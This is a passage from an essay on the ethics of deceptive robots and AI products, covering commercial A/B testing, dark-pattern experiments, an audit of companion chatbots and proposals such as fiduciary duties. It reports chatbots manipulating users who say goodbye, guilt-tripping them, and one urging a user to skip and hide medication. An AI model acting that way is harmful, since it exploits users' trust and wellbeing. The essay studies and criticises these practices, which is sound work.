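The objection counts against a general licence to deceive for good ends, but not necessarily against a narrower rule. A rule that let rehabilitation clinics use false readings only with patients who had agreed, for a fixed period and under outside review, would be much harder to abuse, and reasonable people might well accept it.

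### What happened in medicine

Doctors have long practised benevolent deception. Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote *Decorum*, an ancient Greek text from the Hippocratic tradition, which advises physicians to conceal most things from patients because many have got worse after learning about their condition. In the nineteenth century, the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that patients had no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. Doctors feared that bad news would demoralise patients and slow their recovery, which is close to the reasoning behind the rehabilitation robot.

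The practice lasted well into the twentieth century. When Donald Oken surveyed American doctors in 1961, about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues put the same questions to doctors at a university hospital in the late 1970s, 97 percent preferred to tell them.

Cancer treatment improved, so the diagnosis was less likely to mean death, and patients needed to know what they had in order to choose between treatments. At the same time, courts and codes of research ethics increasingly required informed consent. Surveys had also found that most patients wanted to know their diagnosis. Oken had already concluded that doctors kept silent more out of personal conviction than because of evidence about how the truth affected patients.

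This history gives some support to each version of the objection. Secrecy took decisions away from patients, as the Kantian argument predicts. It was also often unnecessary, and doctors had trusted their own judgement about it for centuries without checking. The history does not prove that every medical deception is wrong, since better treatment explains part of the change, and a cancer diagnosis affects far more of a person's life than a reading of how hard she pushed. *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine* also reports that most respondents to a survey accepted some forms of medical deception. However, the survey did not cover whether they would want to be deceived themselves, which is what a patient's doctor would most need to know.

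Andreas Matthias applied the question to machines in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015). His main concern is users who overestimate what a robot can do, such as an older person who talks to a conversational robot as if it understood everything. He sets out four criteria for permissible deception, based on how it affects the user's autonomy and trust in communication, and argues that deception that meets them can sometimes be the right thing to do. This approach keeps the Kantian concern with autonomy but drops the assumption that deception always damages it. An older woman who accepts a robot's help because she finds it companionable might be able to stay in her own home and make more of her own decisions. But if she trusts it to notice a fall when it has no way of doing so, she is in danger. Since the benefit depends on her liking the robot and not on her misjudging its abilities, a designer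 could try to make it companionable without leading her to overestimate it.

### Do robots have different rules?

People may hold robots to different standards from humans. Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a story about a runaway mining train that would kill four people unless someone diverted it towards one other person. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice the one person, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not doing so. Danaher suggests that people may also expect robots to lie when a lie serves the greater good.

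Studies of deception itself suggest that people accept it no more readily from a robot than from a human, and perhaps less. Chakraborti and Kambhampati found that opinions were almost identical whether a human or a robot misled a human teammate. Respondents to Melo Cruz and colleagues' surveys were generally less accepting of deception by a robot than by a human. Diverting a train is also a different action from lying to a patient, so someone who wants a robot to minimise deaths may still want it to report her strength correctly.

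Even if a survey found a clear preference for robots that lie, it would not settle whether robots should lie. It would show what the respondents expected, and most of them would have been imagining someone else being deceived. Their answers could help predict how many patients would agree to false readings, but respondents could not consent on behalf of a patient who would refuse. The robot's designers are also the ones who decide that it will lie to her, and acting through a robot does not entitle them to a looser standard than they would have to meet in person.

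## How commercial incentives change what gets built

People who object to deception as a means assume that someone decides how far a product will mislead its users. Companies that rely on A/B testing often release the version that performs best in tests, without anyone deciding how much it should mislead. A deception that was meant to help users can then grow until it no longer helps them.

### From a helpful deception to a profitable one

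Suppose that a company rents out the rehabilitation robot by the month. The change could happen like this:

1. A therapist on the staff suggests showing patients 5 percent less force than they used, and the first patients do better.
2. The company wants to know whether the feature works. Recovery takes months and a clinician has to assess it, so the company looks at minutes of training and subscription renewals, which it already records.
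3. An engineer sets up a test in which different patients see readings that are 5, 10 or 15 percent too low.
4. The 10 percent version brings the most renewals, partly because patients train harder and partly because they think they have further to go. The company gives it to everyone.
5. The next test starts from 10 percent.

After a few rounds of testing, some patients who have recovered are still paying. The therapist wanted patients to get better, the engineer ran a fair test, and the manager chose the winning version, so each can truthfully say they did not want to exploit patients. The mistake was to use renewals as a measure of recovery. On Klenk's account, this indifference to patients' reasons is manipulative, even if nobody at the company noticed it.

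A language model can go through a similar process with less human involvement. According to Narwane and colleagues, optimising a chatbot for goals as innocent as friendliness and ease of use can build misleading behaviour into it. They connect this to Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap", in which a learning system behaves in ways that traditional liability rules did not anticipate.

Commercial incentives can affect a design from the first request to build it. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined about a thousand online shop components generated by language models. Prompts that emphasised business interests, such as increasing sales, significantly increased the number of deceptive designs. A shop owner who asks only for a page that sells more may therefore get a deceptive one. Of the prompting strategies tested for reducing such designs, the one centred on values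 worked best.

### An invented model

A small model shows where this kind of testing comes to rest. The numbers are made up for illustration and describe no real product.

Let *d* be the level of deception, with *d* = 0 for an honest product. The user's benefit, compared with the honest product, is 4*d* − *d*². Here 4*d* represents the extra motivation she gets from the false reading, and *d*² represents the harm from being wrong about her own condition, which grows faster as the deception increases. Her benefit is greatest at *d* = 2.

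The company receives half the user's benefit, because satisfied users stay and recommend the product. It also earns 2*d* from the deception itself, for instance when patients renew because they think they still need the robot. Its payoff is therefore ½(4*d* − *d*²) + 2*d*, or 4*d* − ½*d*², which is greatest at *d* = 4. The last two columns subtract an expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

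| Deception *d* | User's benefit | Company's payoff | With a penalty of 2 per unit | With a penalty of 4 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −8 |

Up to *d* = 2, every change that benefits the company also benefits the user. Beyond that point, the company's payoff keeps rising while the user's falls, and the company can't tell from its own figures where this starts. When *d* rises from 2 to 4, the company gains 2 and the user loses 4, which is her entire gain from the deception.

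An expected penalty of 2 per unit cancels what the company earns from the deception itself, leaving only its half-share of the user's benefit. The company then does best at *d* = 2, as she does. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the actual penalty would have to be 20 per unit. An expected penalty of 4 makes the company honest, but the user then gets no benefit, just as she got none at *d* = 4. However, an honest method, such as covering the display, might motivate her equally well, in which case she would lose nothing.

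The company could also earn a larger share of the user's benefit. If its share rose from half to all, it would stop at *d* = 3. Aligning its income with her interests therefore helps, but the company will still use more deception than is best for her as long as it earns something extra from it.

The model treats all patients alike, although a reading that motivates one may discourage another. It leaves out competitors and the sudden loss of trust when users discover the deception. It puts every deception on one scale, as if a falsely low reading and a false declaration of love differed only in amount. It also assumes that someone knows how the user's benefit varies with the amount of deception, but in practice neither the company nor a regulator is likely to know this. And it counts only benefits, so anyone who thinks deception wrongs the patient even when it helps her will not accept *d*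 = 2 as ideal.

### Early experiments on dark patterns

If companies keep whatever works, the designs that spread should be effective. Law professor Strahilevitz (2022) made this inference about dark patterns in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator, but added that how common they are does not prove that they work. Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri had already tested whether they do.

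Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered large samples of American adults a fictitious identity-theft protection service. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers charged them nothing and explained everything afterwards. A draft that appeared online in 2019 was the first scholarship to show experimentally that dark patterns work, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. Mild dark patterns roughly doubled the sign-up rate, and aggressive ones roughly quadrupled it. The mild versions were also less likely to anger people, a combination that another article from the law school calls insidious.

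A company that counted only sign-ups would have chosen the aggressive version. If it had also counted complaints, it might have preferred the mild one, but it could not have learned from either count whether people wanted the service.

Strahilevitz and three colleagues later built an imitation streaming site and recruited more than 1,700 people to sign up for it, each of whom made six privacy choices. Some of them faced dark patterns, in which the site nagged them to reconsider, hid important information, set the defaults against privacy or required extra clicks to protect it. The researchers had told half of the participants to choose the most private settings, but dark patterns still led many of them to give up data. This counts against the defence that such designs only sway people who do not care either way.

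California has since adopted rules against dark patterns, which Strahilevitz helped to draft. In ongoing research, he and others have found that the rules are working, but that companies exploit gaps in them and devise patterns that regulators did not foresee. The invented model is also too simple here, because it penalizes every kind of deception. Real rules cover only the kinds that someone has thought to prohibit, and companies can find others in their next round of testing.

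### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companies earn money from companion chatbots through advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and longer use can increase all three. Their interests conflict most clearly with the user's when the user wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations in three sets of chat records contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half in the longest conversations. The software therefore often receives a clear signal that a user is about to leave.

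The researchers then audited the six most-downloaded companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai, an average of 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

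About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21 percent implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 13 percent described physically holding the user back. The definition of manipulation is broad, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without meaning to manipulate anyone, and a stricter definition would give a lower total.

The audit doesn't explain why the apps differ. Flourish sold no premium extras, which fits an incentive explanation, but its purpose also differed from that of the other apps. Among the other five, the three that carried advertisements had the two highest rates and the lowest. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be possessive because users like them that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies result from optimisation,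 developers' instructions or side effects of training, and whether the designers know about them. The findings are what one would expect if companies selected for engagement, but the researchers did not observe companies doing so.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. Each person then sent a farewell, received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell to an imaginary company's chatbot and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

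| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average further time | Average further messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
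| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The reply that promised one more thing kept them longest, and it did not make them significantly more inclined to quit. A company that tested these replies for both time and complaints would therefore choose it. The comparison may slightly overstate its advantage, because the neutral reply in the second experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now."

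Enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. In another experiment, with 1,160 participants, the chatbot's promise of one more thing raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57. The promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers also read 250 of the Jessie conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent were polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

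The effect is small in absolute terms. The paper's figure of up to 14 times as much engagement refers to messages, and people sent hardly any after a neutral goodbye. The most effective hook kept them 82 seconds longer. Participants also said goodbye because the software told them to, not because they had their own reason to leave. Someone who needs to sleep might leave faster, while someone who has confided in the same chatbot every night for a year might find it much harder to leave. We can't tell from either experiment which is more common.

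Companies can make money from users' attachment to a chatbot as well as from the time they spend on it. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe seven ways in which chatbots exploit people's urge to look after a relationship. They draw on interviews and diaries from people with AI partners, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with Character.AI. Some users said that their chatbots accused them of not really loving them, and that arguing used up their free messages, so they had to pay to make peace. A chatbot that seems needy can also lead users to buy it virtual gifts. For some of the other patterns, the link to revenue is conjecture. Hiniker and colleagues imagine, for example, an app that charges for a companion's deepest secrets. They add that training a chatbot to optimise for income, without regard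 for how it affects people, could produce such behaviour even if nobody planned it.

### Replika and Character.AI

Replika is marketed as "The AI companion who cares". In the audit, 62 of the app's 200 replies were manipulative, which partly supports the reports of emotional blackmail that Babel and colleagues cite. But the audit did not examine sales, and neither source establishes that the company intended the app to reply this way.

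Replika also shows how hard it can be to withdraw an illusion once people depend on it. When the company removed erotic roleplay from the app, some users reacted with something like grief. It would have been kinder to consider their attachment before encouraging it. A company whose users react this way has both a commercial and a humane reason to restore what they miss, and outsiders can't easily tell which one it is acting on.

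Character.AI lets users create and talk to fictional characters. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that US states and foreign regulators have opened investigations, and that private lawsuits alleged the company's chatbots pushed children to self-harm and suicide. The company settled several such suits earlier in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Those settlements ended the suits without a court deciding whether the allegations were true.

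Researchers' observations are narrower. The audit found manipulative replies to 53 of 200 farewells. Hiniker and colleagues quote a conversation in which a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking medication for a mental disorder and to hide the pill from her parents. They suggest that undermining people's confidence in their own judgement makes them dependent, and that a company can charge for that dependence. They may be right, but an over-agreeable model would also explain the reply, since the user had just said she disliked the pills.

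Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and on 4 November the court approved a procedure for selling its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The company named the winning bidders on 2 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered over $32 million, made up of $24.7 million in cash and other consideration, for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. A hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sales go ahead (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

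Smirks and Pangs did not exist until 13 November. Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret, but the judge required disclosure, and the backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Forty-two state attorneys general have moved to block the sale of users' data. They say the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18.

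Lawsuits, investigations and ordinary business trouble may all have contributed to the bankruptcy, so it should not be read simply as the market punishing manipulation. The sale exposes a weakness in judging a deception by the motives of the company behind it. Someone who confided in a character last year may have trusted the business that ran it, but a court can now transfer her conversations to a business she has never heard of. A bankrupt company may also be unable to pay damages in full, so the threat of a large penalty is a weaker deterrent for a start-up that expects either to grow quickly or to fail.

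### When honesty pays

Companies also have commercial reasons not to mislead people. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the neediest and most controlling replies greatly increased people's intention to quit and to warn others. Without being prompted, participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot Jessie was "clingy" and "possessive", and one said that it resembled a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. A company that sent such messages to millions of people could expect a lot of bad publicity.

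Reputation does much less to deter a deception that people barely notice or don't mind. Readers recognised the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, yet they were no more inclined to leave the app or criticise it. The milder dark patterns in the earlier experiment also provoked less anger. Companies concerned about their reputation therefore tend to drop crude tactics and keep subtle ones.

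Dissatisfied customers do not always leave. Eßmeyer, Gunawan and colleagues, in *Bridge Over Troubled Water*, cite studies in which dark patterns reduced people's satisfaction and their trust in brands, and infer that these designs hurt the services that rely on them. But they also cite research that found a mismatch between how satisfied people say they are with social media and how they use it. If people keep using a product they resent, their resentment does the company little harm.

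Competition helps most where people can compare products and switch easily. Eßmeyer and colleagues note that smaller companies may even share an interest with users against a dominant firm. An honest maker of rehabilitation robots could advertise that its readings are accurate, and clinics, which buy many machines and keep records, could check the claim. A lonely person choosing a companion is less able to check such claims, largely because of unequal power. Competition can also work against users. An app that lets its users go to bed loses that usage time, and a rival that keeps them talking may have more money to spend on attracting new users.

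The audit gives little support to the common suggestion that subscriptions are a remedy for manipulation because a company that charges a fixed fee earns nothing directly from an extra minute of chat. Replika, which carried no advertisements, had more than twice the manipulation rate of Chai, which did. A subscription business still needs renewals, and it may see constant use as the best way to get them. With the rehabilitation robot, the monthly fee itself creates the conflict.

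A clinic could instead pay the robot's maker for each patient who recovers. The maker would then lose money by keeping healthy patients in training. But it would gain by declaring patients recovered too early, so someone else would have to measure their recovery.

Some profitable deceptions do help the user. In the invented model, the whole range up to *d* = 2 benefits both sides, and a ban would leave the patient worse off if she had no honest alternative. De Freitas and colleagues also draw on their earlier research, in which AI companions reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Even if part of that comfort depends on a false impression that the chatbot cares, the comfort does not justify the manipulative farewells, which came after the user had finished the conversation she wanted and did not add to her enjoyment.

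### Proposals from the 2026 CHI workshop

Eßmeyer, Gunawan and their colleagues organised a workshop at CHI 2026, a major human-computer interaction conference, on aligning commercial incentives with ethical design. They wanted to bring academics and industry together instead of treating users and companies as opponents. They point out that designers often have good values but their organisations prevent them from acting on them, and that some designers say they can't easily find guidelines. Teaching designers more ethics would therefore achieve little if their employers kept rewarding the same results.

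Hiniker and colleagues' contribution to the workshop comes closest to changing those rewards. They propose that companies should:

- never optimise for engagement or attachment;
- design for attachment only where it serves a specific goal of the user's, as it might in therapy;
- guide users back towards relationships with other people;
- test chatbots regularly for manipulative behaviour and unhealthy attachment;
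- consider serving each user through a changing team of chatbots, so that she becomes less attached to any one of them.

A ban on optimising for engagement would bar a company from replacing recovery with renewals as its measure of success. The ban would be hard to enforce on its own, because a company has to look at its income and will notice which version earns more. Regular testing would help. Using the method from the audit of farewells, a company could say goodbye to its product 200 times before each release, count the manipulative replies and find out where they come from. It could do this cheaply, though it would also have to look for tactics that nobody has yet listed.

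Hiniker and colleagues got the idea of a changing team of chatbots from users who said that an upgrade had broken the feeling of a relationship. The break distressed these users but also weakened an artificial attachment. A team that changed from the beginning might prevent the attachment without causing the distress. It would also take away the familiar companion that many people are paying for, so a company that adopted it alone might lose those customers to a competitor.

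A milder proposal is to tell people what a design is doing as it happens. In *Design Transparency Labels*, Graziosi and Passarella suggest short notices inside an app, with a control beside them. After a video ends, for example, a label might read "4 videos autoplayed so far" and offer a switch to turn autoplay off. They argue that companies would benefit because users would trust them more and stay longer, and that competition from networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon could strengthen this effect.

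They argue this but have not tested it. If many people used the switch, the company would lose viewing time immediately and might gain trust later. It could also test different labels and keep the one that the fewest people acted on. In a companion app, a control that switched off manipulative farewells would do more good than the label beside it.

Requiring a designer to justify a deception before launch would catch some bad ideas, but a single review would miss later changes. A clinic might approve readings that are 5 percent too low and never hear that the error had grown to 20 percent. To prevent this, the company would need to seek approval again whenever testing changed the size or purpose of the deception.

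At a different CHI 2026 workshop, Xie, Eslami and Zimmerman (2026), in *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise*, argued that researchers should stop treating ethics and business as opposed and look for designs that serve both. They propose ideation, or generating many alternatives before choosing one. For the farewell, a team might consider a chatbot that says good night and offers to continue the story tomorrow at a time the user picks. The user would get her sleep, and the company would probably get a return visit. The company would still have to accept fewer minutes of use that night, and whether it did would depend on which metrics its managers had chosen.

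## Unequal power and whose values should come first

Managers choose those metrics, and users seldom learn what they are. When friends deceive each other for kind reasons, each has a fair chance of finding out and can do the same in return, but a user is not in that position with a company. People usually defend benevolent deception by saying that the user agreed to it or would agree if she knew. Both defences depend on her having more power than she normally has.

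### What the company has and the user lacks

The company knows what its product does, and the user usually can't check. A rehabilitation patient, for example, has no second gauge to compare with the screen. Courts have trouble checking too. *Deception by Design*, a law article, points out that a business may use thousands of versions of an app or advertisement, each aimed at a small group, and that nobody can analyse them all for a lawsuit. A company may be right when it claims that patients would approve of its low readings if they knew about them, but it is often the only party with the evidence.

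The company may also learn a user's weak points as she uses the product. Someone who tells a companion chatbot every night that she is afraid of being abandoned has told the company what would keep her talking. Such knowledge weakens consent, because the company can test the wording and timing of its requests for permission. If it asks a patient to accept false readings just after a discouraging session, in words that have worked on similar patients, her "yes" is poor evidence that the deception suits her.

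Even informed consent can go out of date, because the company can change the product after a patient has bought it. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users so that some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative ones. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) recounts that people who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer themselves. A patient who agreed to slightly low readings has not agreed to an update that lowers them further, and former patients' approval does not cover a version they never used.

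Leaving also becomes harder with time. In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, the law professor Hartzog (2015) describes his family's robot vacuum cleaner, which they named Rocco. He imagines a later model from a less scrupulous company, with a cute face and a voice. After years of service, it coughs, calls him "Daddy" and tells him it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. The plea would have been absurd on the day of purchase. People can also become attached to robots without faces. Hartzog quotes an account of a test of a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. An American colonel stopped the test because he couldn't bear to watch the robot drag itself along.

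When a product is hard to leave, continued use is weak evidence that users approve of its deception, though a company might argue that anyone who minded could stop using it. Hartzog cites an old example from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, of sellers who take apart a household appliance for "inspection" and refuse to reassemble it until the customer signs a service contract. A companion company has a similar but gentler hold on its users, who can't take a year of conversations to a competitor.

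Sometimes the user did not choose the product, as when a care home buys a robot for its residents or a parent buys one for a child. Hartzog reports research in which children told robots secrets that they would not trust to adults. A parent might be glad to read those secrets and might accept any pretence that drew them out, but the robot is deceiving the child. Parents do make decisions for small children, but their authority is meant for the child's benefit and doesn't obviously extend to deceptions that mainly suit the parent. Sales figures are also a poor measure of how well these products serve their users, since a care home may renew its contract because residents are quiet at night, whether they are content or have stopped asking for anyone.

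### Digital market manipulation

*Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) explains how several of these advantages reinforce one another. It builds on 1999 work by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who used the term "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit customers' mental shortcuts. For instance, a price of $9.99 seems closer to $9 than to $10. Calo calls this exploitation "nudging for profit". Such tricks worked on everybody in the same way, and each earned companies only a little.

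People now shop through devices that somebody else designed. The company can record what each customer does, control everything she sees and approach her at a moment of its own choosing instead of waiting for her to enter a shop. Calo expected companies to use this position in several ways:

- **Finding new weaknesses.** A company could search millions of purchases for occasions when people acted against their own interests, note what those occasions had in common and wait for the same circumstances to recur. If people paid too much for silver jewellery after power cuts, the company could profit without knowing why.
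- **Disclosure ratcheting.** A company can use what it knows about someone to get her to reveal more. In experiments, people answered personal questions more readily if a computer first offered a fact about itself, such as the year it was made.
- **Persuasion profiling.** The company matches the pitch to the person. Someone who tends to follow the crowd sees a toothpaste described as "best selling", while someone who worries about missing out sees "while supplies last".

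Calo sees something new in combining a good salesman's ability to size up a customer with an advertiser's ability to reach millions of people, and he calls this "the systemization of the personal". Much of this was prediction in 2014, and Calo admits to some speculation. In a published reply, Vladeck accepted the main argument but thought that some factors might reduce the risks, and that regulators could do more with their existing powers than Calo supposed. Companion chatbots fit the prediction rather well, because every conversation is personal and one company can hold millions of them at once.

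Calo also describes updates that made a product seem better without improving it. Apple changed the look of its progress bar so that downloads appeared to go faster, and researchers found that the new design made a wait feel 11 percent shorter. After complaints about the iPhone's reception, Apple reportedly redrew the signal indicator so that one bar looked about as big as two had before. The progress bar could count as benevolent deception, since a wait that feels shorter is less tedious. The signal bars are harder to defend, because a customer with poor reception might have wanted to return the phone. Apple had the same power to make both changes, and owners had as little say in the harmless one as in the other.

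Calo does not think unequal power is wrong in itself. A website that adapts to a visitor's poor eyesight, for example, uses personal information to help her. Calo proposes that courts and regulators intervene only where the company's incentives clearly diverge from the consumer's. A buyer's estate agent knows more than the buyer about the market and the seller, and earns a larger commission if the buyer pays more, so some jurisdictions require the agent to deal fairly with the buyer. A florist who raises the price because a customer has just quarrelled with her spouse would be another case for intervention.

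This is a sensible limit for a regulator with few staff. The regulator would not act on the rehabilitation robot while the patient is still far from recovered, but would step in when she is nearly well and her renewal is due. However, the limit does not cover a company that overrides the user's choice even though its incentives match hers. If the robot's maker earned money only when patients recovered, it could still lower the readings of a patient who would have refused.

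### The robot that looks away

Margot Kaminski and colleagues devised the example of a robot that averts its eyes while a hidden camera keeps recording. The averted eyes harm the user more than the camera does. A user who sees a camera on the wall can choose how to appear in front of it, but the robot's gesture leads her to believe she has privacy.

Danaher argues that this is betrayal, drawing on the philosopher Avishai Margalit. Margalit distinguishes thin relations, such as a contractual sale, from thick ones, such as friendship and family. Shared memories and a sense of belonging hold a thick relation together, and the people in it owe each other loyalty. To betray someone is to give her good reason to rethink what the relation meant. Betrayal normally involves a third party, as in an affair. With the robot, this would be whoever receives the recording.

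Danaher holds that a machine can enter a thick relation with someone if it shares her days, laughs with her and helps her. He adds that companies that sell robots as friends should not be excused from the duties of friendship just because the friend is a robot. A driverless car or a coffee-making robot can stay in a thin relation. So a navigation app that gave false travel times would break an ordinary expectation but would hardly betray anyone. A companion that professes friendship comes much closer to betrayal if the company has tuned it to prolong every session. The tuning is a function that the user can't see, and it works against her when she wants to leave.

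Danaher accepts an odd consequence of the argument, which is that it explains the special harm of betrayal only if the robot's friendship was genuine enough to betray. Turkle and others who consider such friendships illusory would have to describe the harm differently, and he thinks they would find that hard. It doesn't seem so hard, because a woman whose new friend turns out to be a swindler can still say the swindler betrayed her trust, even though the friendship was never real. Critics of robot friendship can say the same about the company, which invited the user's trust and then exploited it.

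A care home might record residents with a robot's hidden camera for their own good, to notice when they fall. Danaher's case is strongest where the deception harms the user's interests, so he need not call this betrayal. But the robot doesn't need to avert its eyes to detect a fall. The home could keep the robot's eyes pointed at the resident whenever the camera was on, so she would at least know that something was watching.

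### Whom the robot serves

Hartzog, an affiliate of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), thinks the most important question is "whom does the robot serve". In Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us*, he says that if we want robots to be loyal to the people who buy them, we need a business model in which the makers don't exploit those people or sell their data. Danaher gives a slightly different answer. He thinks the robot should be loyal to the end user, who shares her life with it, and that its makers and owners are outsiders to that relationship.

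The two answers differ when the buyer is a care home. Suppose a resident tells her robot that she hides her sleeping pills. A robot loyal to the buyer would report her, while one loyal to her might keep the secret or urge her to talk to a nurse. Danaher adds that a robot can owe loyalty to several people, as a person with several friends does. That is true, but a person can judge each secret as it comes up, whereas the company that makes the robot has to decide much of this in advance, for every resident in every home.

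A better business model would help, though it is hard to specify. Calo proposes requiring companies to offer a paid version of their services with stronger privacy protection. That would reduce their need to sell data, but payment alone doesn't make a company loyal to its users, as Replika's farewells suggest.

Another approach is to require this loyalty by law. Lawyers, trustees and doctors have *fiduciary* duties, which means they must put a client's interests ahead of their own in the matters she entrusts to them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's personal information. Danaher considers fiduciary duties a possible protection against deceptive robots, one that would not require anyone to be friends with a machine. He notes that these duties now cover only a narrow range of professional relationships, so lawmakers would have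 to extend them. Under such a duty, a company that learned that a user feared abandonment could not use that fear to keep her online.

The main objection is that company directors, whom Danaher lists as fiduciaries, already owe loyalty to the company and, in practice, to its shareholders. If guilt-inducing farewells raise revenue, a director who also owed loyalty to users would have conflicting duties. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019.

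A duty of loyalty to users can conflict with directors' duty to shareholders, but so can other legal duties. Directors must obey safety and employment laws even when this costs shareholders money, and the law could give a duty to users the same priority. The greater difficulty is that such a duty is vague. Managers who must act "in the user's interests" will tend to conclude that her interests match the company's. A specific rule, such as a ban on using what a user has confided to delay her goodbye, leaves them less room to do this.

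Loyalty also doesn't settle whether benevolent deception is acceptable. A devoted trustee can be sure he knows best, and a perfectly loyal company could deceive a user every day for what it believed was her own good.

### Four answers, tested on two products

In a version of Adar's example of false journey times, a navigation app shows a habitually late woman that her 30-minute drive to work will take 40 minutes, so she leaves earlier and arrives on time. A companion product discourages a lonely user from logging off at night by telling her how quiet it will be without her. Whether either product is acceptable depends partly on whose values should prevail.

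| Whose values prevail | App that pads travel times | Companion that discourages leaving |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own informed preferences | Acceptable if she wants to be punctual by this means | Unacceptable, unless she asked for it in advance |
| Her welfare, as experts judge it | Acceptable if punctuality does her more good than the lost time | Usually unacceptable, with a possible exception in a crisis |
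| Whatever the market rewards | Acceptable if customers keep using it | Acceptable, and probably common |
| Publicly decided rules | Depends on the rule; an optional setting is a likely compromise | Depends on the rule; a ban is possible |

The case for putting the user's own preferences first is that she knows things about her life that nobody else does. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Manipulation As Theft* that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion all replace a person's choices about her own life with those of outsiders who lack critical information. The late driver might spend those ten minutes at breakfast with her children and think them worth an occasional reprimand. Or she might be tired of apologising and welcome the help, like people who set their own watches fast.

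However, she would need to know about the side effects. If the app pads every journey, her mother's house will also seem further away, and she may visit less often. She didn't ask for that when she asked for help getting to work, so an app that respected her preferences would pad only the journeys she named.

The companion case is difficult because her preferences change during the day. At lunchtime she wants to be asleep by eleven, but at eleven she wants to keep talking. A company could always cite whichever preference suited it. The lunchtime preference seems the better guide, because she forms it when nobody is trying to keep her talking. The company could let her decide at lunchtime what the companion may do at bedtime. This prevents the bedtime conversation from influencing her decision, but it does not help someone whose settled preferences have changed after a year of use.

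Experts are more helpful with the companion than with the app. A sleep researcher or a psychiatrist may know that late conversations are making a lonely user worse before she notices. An expert might also defend delaying her farewell one night if she seemed likely to harm herself and a counsellor was on the way. But an expert has little to offer on the value of ten minutes at breakfast. Sunstein adds that people can learn from their own mistakes and may even have a right to make them. A driver whose app quietly corrects her lateness never learns how long her journey takes. Another practical problem is that the company would probably choose and pay the experts.

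The attraction of leaving the matter to the market is that nobody has to decide what is good for millions of different people, since each can choose the product she likes. This works tolerably well for the navigation app, because a driver can check the estimate against her watch when she arrives and, if she dislikes the padding, switch to another app in a minute. But drivers who suspected padding might run two apps to compare them, and Calo counts such self-protection as a burden of manipulation.

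The market works badly in the case of the companion. As in the experiments on farewells, a company can profit from extra minutes users did not enjoy. Hanson and Kysar argued that competition makes this worse, since companies that refuse to exploit a weakness may lose out to those that do. Sunstein (2025), in *Preventing Theft*, observes that people sometimes buy goods they wish did not exist. If so, a purchase does not always show that the buyer is better off for having the option. When a care home pays for the companion, the market rewards what pleases the care home.

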